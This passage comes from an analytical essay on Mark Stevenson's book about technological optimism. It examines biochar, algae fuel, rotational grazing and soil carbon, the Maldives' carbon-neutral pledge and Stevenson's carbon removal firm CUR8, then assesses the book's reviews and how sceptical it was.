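In New Zealand, Stevenson met the directors of two small companies. One of them, Carbonscape, made biochar, a charcoal from plant matter that can hold carbon in soil for a long time. A plant takes carbon dioxide from the air as it grows, and most of it goes back when the plant rots. Heating the plant with very little oxygen instead drives off gases and oils and leaves carbon in a form that microbes digest very slowly. Carbonscape heated wood with microwaves. Chris Turney, one of its founders, had discovered the principle as a teenager when he left a potato in the oven far too long.

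Stevenson had high hopes for charcoal in his New Statesman article. He quotes Johannes Lehmann, a soil scientist at Cornell, who says that charring all the world's farm waste could "halt the increase" in atmospheric carbon and lower the level by 0.7 billion tonnes a year. It's hard to see how it could halt the increase, since the air was gaining 4 or 5 billion tonnes of carbon a year at the time. But recent evidence supports 0.7 billion tonnes as an amount that could be removed. It equals about 2.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Fuss and colleagues cite evidence for a sustainable limit of up to 2.7 billion. They warn that costs could keep the real total below 0.1 billion.

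Biochar has done better than any other carbon removal method Stevenson saw. Smith and colleagues estimate that it removed 1.46 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2023 and almost a thousand times as much as air capture. About two thirds of this came from wood, so trees had usually absorbed the carbon in earlier years. The total is less than a thousandth of the sustainable limit.

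Carbonscape has moved away from the idea of burying carbon in fields as charcoal. It worked out how to turn wood chips into graphite for batteries, which may be a better business, and in 2023 it raised $18 million from investors including the Finnish forestry company Stora Enso.

Aquaflow skimmed wild algae off sewage ponds and turned them into fuel and chemicals, which also left the water much cleaner. Because it took whatever was already growing there, it didn't have to feed a chosen species and keep out other species, as most algae companies did. But it still had to process a lot of water. If a litre of pond water holds half a gram of dry algae, a company has to process 2,000 litres to get one kilogram, and only part of that becomes fuel. Aquaflow was soon experimenting with mixtures of algae and wood. It never sold algae fuel on a commercial scale, and neither did much richer companies.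 ExxonMobil began a large algae programme in 2009 and had pulled out by early 2023.

### Sheep that move like wildebeest

The Australian chapter is about soil carbon, which some farming and grazing methods are said to increase. Stevenson retold much of it in the New Statesman. At a conference in Manchester, he saw Tony Lovell, an Australian accountant, show photographs of two neighbouring ranches in Mexico, one a dust bowl and the other lush. Both had the same soil and rainfall, and Lovell's business partner, Bruce Ward, attributed the difference to how they were managed.

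Ward and Lovell took Stevenson to New South Wales. Tim and Karen Wright's sheep farm there was green after nine years of low rainfall, and the couple had tripled their flock with half the labour usually needed for one that size. Elsewhere, Ward and Lovell showed Stevenson a fence with an almost bare paddock on one side and knee-deep grass, some of it dying, on the other.

They explain that grass grows from buds at the base of the plant, which need light. Uneaten grass shades its own buds and dies, but if animals stay in one place, they bite off each new shoot and the plant never recovers. Wild herds avoid both problems because they bunch together against predators, eat the tops and move on. In the Serengeti, they don't come back for about a year. A farmer can imitate this by fencing land into small paddocks and moving one big herd through them, with only a day or two in each. When an animal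 bites a plant, some of the roots die back too. Most of that root matter rots, but a little stays in the soil as carbon, and richer soil holds more water.

Stevenson wrote that "just 1 per cent" more organic carbon in the world's farmed grasslands would offset nearly 12 years of carbon dioxide emissions. The arithmetic works only if "1 per cent" means one percentage point of the soil's mass. A hectare has about 3,600 tonnes of soil in its top 30 centimetres, so one percentage point is 36 tonnes of carbon, or 132 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 3.5 billion hectares, that comes to about 460 billion tonnes, or some 12 years of emissions. If the soil starts at 2% carbon, adding one percentage point means increasing its carbon by half, whereas increasing its carbon by 1% would offset about three months of emissions.

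Fuss and colleagues report cautious estimates that soils in croplands and grasslands together could store between 0.5 and 3.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, counting all methods rather than just grazing. Even at the top rate, storing 460 billion tonnes would take about 135 years, and soils stop gaining carbon long before that. They can also lose the carbon again in a drought or if a farmer returns to earlier methods.

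The evidence for the grazing method itself is mixed. Stanley and colleagues (2018) measured a very large gain on a Michigan farm, about 3.6 tonnes of carbon per hectare per year over four years, but the land was degraded and so had the most room to improve. Sanderman and colleagues (2015) compared rotational with ordinary grazing in South Australia, closer to the farms Stevenson describes, and found no significant difference in soil carbon. The pictures that astonished Stevenson aren't enough to show that the method works, because the land on each side of the fence is run by a different farmer, and the better farmer may also keep fewer animals or pay more attention.

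Stevenson was also too quick to dismiss methane. He wrote that if Ward and Lovell were right, the problem was too little grass rather than too many cattle. Garnett and colleagues (2017), in *Grazed and Confused?*, estimated that better grazing could offset 20% to 60% of the emissions from grazing animals, and only under generous assumptions. Soil also eventually stops gaining carbon, while cattle continue to emit methane.

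The method can still be useful on a dry farm. The Wrights had grass, which matters to a farmer whatever happens to the carbon. Ward and Lovell wanted government to pay farmers who raise their soil carbon, and Australia passed a law for such payments in 2011. It issued its first credits for soil carbon in 2019. Some soil scientists have since warned that wet years, rather than management, may explain much of the early gain.

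### The Maldives

Stevenson ended this part of the tour in the Maldives, where most of the land is less than a metre above the sea. On 17 October 2009, President Mohamed Nasheed and his ministers sat at desks on the seabed in diving gear and signed a call for cuts in emissions. Stevenson watched, and later interviewed Nasheed about his plans. Earlier that year Nasheed had promised to make the country carbon neutral within a decade, mainly by replacing diesel generators with solar and wind power. The change would have little direct effect on the climate, because the Maldives produces less than 0.01% of the world's carbon dioxide. Nasheed hoped that if a poor country could do it, richer ones would have no excuse not to.

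In his interview with Stevenson, Nasheed offered one tip for the future: "Never give up hope, you know? Never give up. Just keep moving." He lost power on 7 February 2012, after weeks of protests and a police mutiny. He said he had resigned at gunpoint, but an official inquiry with Commonwealth support found there had been no coup. In 2015 a court sentenced him to 13 years in prison, in a trial that human rights groups condemned, and the next year he went into exile in Britain. He returned in 2018 and later became speaker of parliament. In 2021 a bomb nearly killed him.

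His plan failed. At the end of the decade the country still generated nearly all its electricity from diesel, and its emissions had risen. In 2020 a later government set a new target of net zero by 2030, on condition that other countries helped to pay. By then solar power was cheaper than diesel on many islands, so politics and the difficulty of financing and connecting equipment across nearly 200 inhabited islands explain the failure better than cost does.

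### From machines to markets

In his next book, *We Do Things Differently* (2017), Stevenson again travels across four continents to meet outsiders and comes home hopeful. This time he starts from failing systems, including schools, healthcare, government, food and energy, and looks for people who have found better ways to run them. Instead of immortality and the singularity, he covers people such as Peter Dearman, an English inventor who built an engine that runs on liquid air. Air liquefies at about −190°C and expands roughly 700-fold when it warms up again, enough to push a piston. A power company can make the liquid when electricity is plentiful and use it later. Profile Books now says that the two books map "existing and proven solutions". That overstates the case for the first book, since Lackner and Konarka had not yet shown that they could sell anything at a profit.

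Stevenson later founded the carbon removal company CUR8 with the climate scientist Gabrielle Walker and Marta Krupinska, in 2022 according to Preqin's *Cur8 Earth Limited*. Krupinska told Maddyness that Stevenson and Walker had found that neither buyers nor policymakers understood carbon removal. CUR8 checks removal projects and buys credits from those it trusts on behalf of companies that want to cancel out their emissions. Google's venture fund led a £5.3 million investment in 2023, according to Chowdhry's *CUR8* (2023), and Airbus's fund led a later round, according to Decarbonfuse's *CUR8 Raises Seed Round Led By Airbus Ventures*.

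The founders told The Next Web (2023) that they wanted CUR8 to handle 10% of the world's carbon removals over the next 25 years or more. How much business that means depends on another exponential trend, the growth in removals. Smith and colleagues find that removals by new methods, which exclude forests, grew by 36% a year between 2020 and 2025, to about 2 million tonnes. If that growth continued, they would reach a billion tonnes in about 2045. But the first edition of the same report, using companies' announcements, had projected more than 11 million tonnes for 2025.

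Stevenson now has a financial interest in the industry's success, so his optimism about it deserves more scrutiny than it did in 2011. Still, checking projects is useful. In their previous edition, Smith and colleagues estimated that air capture removed 4,000 tonnes in 2023, assuming that Climeworks' Orca plant in Iceland had run at full capacity. Their revised figures imply that the plant removed about 80 tonnes.

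## What did reviewers praise and criticise?

Most reviewers liked the book. The day after it came out in Britain, Helen Lewis wrote in the New Statesman that it had received "stellar reviews all over the place". She called it one of the most interesting science books she had read for a long time, though she was not entirely disinterested, since she was also promoting Stevenson's article in that week's issue. Stuart Kelly in the Scotsman and Marek Kohn in the Financial Times were less positive, and both objected to Stevenson's tone.

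The book's British publisher, Profile Books, quotes two words from the Sunday Times review: "Infectiously enthusiastic". The bookseller Schweitzer names the reviewer as James McConnachie. Powell's, an American bookseller, prints the same two words followed by an ellipsis, so McConnachie's sentence probably continued, perhaps with something less flattering. Publishers pick such phrases to sell books, so these quotations are much weaker evidence than the complete reviews by Chemistry World, The Earthbound Report, Zoe Morris of The Bookbag or Bryan Walker.

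Some of the warmest endorsements came from people who knew Stevenson. Chris Anderson, the curator of the TED conferences, wrote that Stevenson "wears no blindfold", but Anderson is also one of the book's interviewees, according to The Earthbound Report. The science writer Michael Brooks called Stevenson "optimistic without being naive". Stevenson told The Bookbag that he and Brooks were working on a live comedy project.

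Powell's also lists several tributes to Stevenson's stand-up comedy among the book's reviews, including one from the Lichfield Mercury that reads only "Tall." Its quotation from The Atlantic matches Maria Popova's review on The Marginalian word for word. Popova wrote for both, so this is probably one review counted twice. There were therefore fewer independent reviews of the book than the publicity suggests, though the praise may all be sincere.

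### The jokes

Profile quotes praise from the Scotsman for "dozens of laugh-out-loud moments", but Kelly, in the same newspaper, complained of "inappropriate, wise-cracking levity throughout". Schweitzer credits the praise to a different writer, Jim Ferguson, so Profile was not quoting Kelly's review selectively. Kelly did like the book's conceit of asking how much like science fiction the future is going to be, which he calls "neat" in an extract from his review.

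The Financial Times's verdict is less clear. Profile quotes the paper on Stevenson's "grand tour of charismatic technologies and their prophets" and his "impressive list of interviewees", without naming the reviewer. Kohn wrote that "trivialities get in the way of the important details gathered on his tour". These quotations could easily come from one review, since a critic might admire the people Stevenson met but dislike how he used the meetings. "Prophets" may not be a compliment, because people usually have to take a prophet on faith.

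Kohn's complaint has some force because the book is crowded. In the American edition, no chapter has more than about 23 pages to cover the journey, the person, the jokes and the science. Andy Wilkins, a reader on Goodreads, wanted to know how the inventions had progressed but gave up on the book in 2012. He couldn't stand the "blokeish" style, the details of what scientists looked like, or the "deeply deeply unfunny jokes", and skipping them didn't help. Morris, who gave the book four and a half stars out of five, enjoyed the descriptions of the scientists, which she thought gave a feel for "the bodies behind the minds".

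The case for the jokes is that they bring in people who would otherwise not read about science at all. Stevenson told The Bookbag that many of his emails opened with "I don't normally read science books but…". A Goodreads member who needed a book about the future for a library reading challenge in 2021 had already tried two others and found them far too dry and technical. This one made her laugh. (Another member, apparently doing the same challenge that month, called it "fairly dry".)

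But clear explanation and comedy are separate skills, so Stevenson could presumably have cut some of the jokes without losing clarity. Many of the reviewers who recommended the book to lay readers mainly praised the explanation. The Sydney Morning Herald admired his ability to put "even the most complex scientific problems" in terms a layperson could easily understand. Wired's GeekDad called the book "coherent and entertaining", and the Christian Science Monitor, as Powell's quotes it, credited him with "a teacher's knack for translating complexities" as well as a comic's commentary.

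Natalie Jubb's Goodreads review suggests that the jokes did less damage than Kohn feared. She hadn't noticed that Stevenson was a comedian, and was startled to find punch lines at the end of paragraphs "full of science". If those paragraphs are typical, the jokes usually follow the explanations rather than replace them. This wouldn't answer Kelly, who thought the levity inappropriate. A joke about death or a drowning country can be in poor taste however well the author has explained the science.

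The foreign editions are a modest test of how much the book depends on its jokes, since jokes often suffer in translation. By November 2015 it had appeared in Dutch, German, Spanish, Turkish, Estonian, Hungarian, Lithuanian, Korean and Polish, and the publisher Abrams now counts ten languages. These editions mostly show that foreign publishers expected the book to sell, but a reader who reviewed it in Dutch on Goodreads in 2019 found it down-to-earth, sharp and funny, and one who wrote in Hungarian found the style hugely entertaining. Of the site's 532 ratings, 72% are four or five stars, and the average is about 3.9. People who choose to read a book about optimism are probably more inclined to like it than newspaper critics are.

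### Was he sceptical enough?

Chemistry World wrote that Stevenson never meets an idea with scepticism, and found this refreshing because it thought most science books concentrate too much on facts and too little on theories. It also praised him for writing about what would soon reach people's homes instead of "the prototypes of yesteryear that never made the grade". But Konarka, a solar company featured in the book, had gone bankrupt just before the paperback under review came out.

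Other readers judged the book differently. Walker called its optimism "cautious, with plenty of doubt and acknowledgment of negative possibilities". The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Powell's, found the interviews "sharp and fascinating". An American blogger praised Stevenson's "intelligent skepticism" in *Great Books, Part I of ∞* (2011) and said he always pressed interviewees who tried to avoid tough questions. The blogger said they had begun corresponding with Stevenson only after reading and admiring an advance copy.

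By January 2011, some reviewers had accused Stevenson of looking through rose-coloured spectacles, while others had dwelt on his discussions of disaster and his "scepticism of pure techno-fixes". He told The Bookbag that however hard he tried, people took what they wanted from the book. In his view, it "walks straight down the middle".

This is a weak defence, because complaints from opposite sides don't show that a writer has struck the right balance. He may be too cautious about one question and too credulous about another, as Stevenson seems to have been. The doubts Walker reports are about what would happen if the technology worked, such as people living too long or someone turning biotechnology into a weapon. Walker describes a very clear explanation of Lackner's air capture machine and Stevenson's obvious enthusiasm for it, but mentions no doubts about its cost.

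Stevenson's trust in inventors matters because readers repeated the inventors' claims. Lewis stated as fact in the New Statesman that Lackner had developed a "cheap and efficient" way to scrub carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Jubb concluded that money to build more scrubbers was "all that is required" to start lowering carbon dioxide levels. Another Goodreads reader wrote in 2013 that Stevenson explained the threat of climate change but "doesn't really assess how realistic the claims are" for the inventions meant to address it. The later history of air capture and printed solar cells supports his criticism.

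A layman can test a claim by asking people with relevant experience. One Australian reader on Goodreads, who loved the chapter about farms in his own country, described it to relatives who had grown up on dairy farms. They were mildly curious, but they doubted that such small paddocks were practical and were wary of accountants buying farms. He still liked the idea but wanted to see the numbers. Stevenson could have done the same with a rival manufacturer or a customer who had decided not to buy, but none of the complete reviews mentions him doing so. New Scientist, which liked the book, wrote that he "weaves the most promising aspects of each" field into one grand vision. Selecting those aspects will leave out many of the reasons for doubt.

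Some readers also reported factual errors. One lost confidence on reading that Aristotle was a student of Socrates, who died about fifteen years before Aristotle was born. Aristotle studied under Plato. The Hungarian reader said the genetics chapter contained an outright falsehood, and was puzzled because Stevenson didn't need it to make his case. Walker, however, found "a great deal of accurate and useful information". He had written articles about both of the New Zealand companies in the book, so his judgement deserves some weight, at least on those pages.

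### Too much technology?

The Earthbound Report's reviewer enjoyed the book but couldn't get excited about many of the things Stevenson celebrates. The reviewer argued that culture and politics decide how far a technology spreads, and gave North Korea as the extreme case. The reviewer also objected on moral grounds, unable to care about space travel "when a billion people lack running water" and suspecting that if anyone found a way to live forever, Donald Trump would be first in line. The review concludes with the prediction that beliefs, rather than technologies, will make the biggest difference to the future.

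Running water is a good example, because pipes and pumps are old inventions and people without it mostly lack money and competent government. The book's contents also partly support the objection. Of the thirteen chapters before the conclusions, only those on the Australian farms and the Maldives seem to be mainly about something other than science or machines. The reviewer liked the farms best, as an example of a simple change in how people manage land. In the comments under the review, the reviewer said that poverty and biodiversity got only single sentences, then withdrew this as unfair because Stevenson discusses both alongside other subjects.

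Those comments also contain an argument about economic growth that isn't in the review. If an economy halves the resources it uses for each unit of output but doubles its output, it uses as much as before. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, so efficiency has to improve by roughly 2% a year just to stop total resource use from rising. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on efficiency alone, but less of one for solar power, which emits so little carbon per unit of electricity that doubling the amount generated still leaves emissions far below those from coal.

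Stevenson and his critic are closer on institutions than the review suggests. Focus magazine, in a passage Schweitzer reproduces, thought the book's "killer punch" was that people have 21st-century technology while schooling, work and ideas of retirement haven't changed since the industrial revolution. In The Bookbag interview, Stevenson blamed the lack of widespread access to space on "politics, not possibilities", and said he would miss emotional and institutional innovations more than technological ones. Elevate's biography of him shows he was already working as a speaker and consultant on "institutional innovation" in 2011. His belief that people can't make a better future unless they can imagine one is also a claim about the power of beliefs.

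The reviewer still has a point about what Stevenson chose to investigate. He travelled to see prototypes, but no reviewer mentions him visiting a school or a ministry that had successfully reformed itself. He calls for reform mainly in the conclusions, without examining a working example as closely as he examines a solar cell or a robot. Tony Lawrence, who reviewed the book on Goodreads in 2025, had no doubt that people could save the planet "many times over with the right will", but found no blueprint for motivating and coordinating them, though he acknowledged that nobody else has one.

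The Earthbound Report goes too far in ranking beliefs above technologies. The German subsidies that helped make solar panels cheap depended on voters who cared about clean energy. But once the panels were cheap, people who didn't care about the climate bought them too.

Stevenson has since moved some way towards his critic. In *Discovering the roadmap to a better future*, which accompanies a later conversation with Stevenson, Phil McKinney reports that Stevenson now regards technology as the question, and wants innovators and policymakers to ask how an invention will affect society before they call it a success. His second book accordingly starts with failing systems. He still sees a role for inventions, though. According to McKinney, he has found that successful changes come from the bottom up, and that the catalyst is either a new technology or a new way of thinking.
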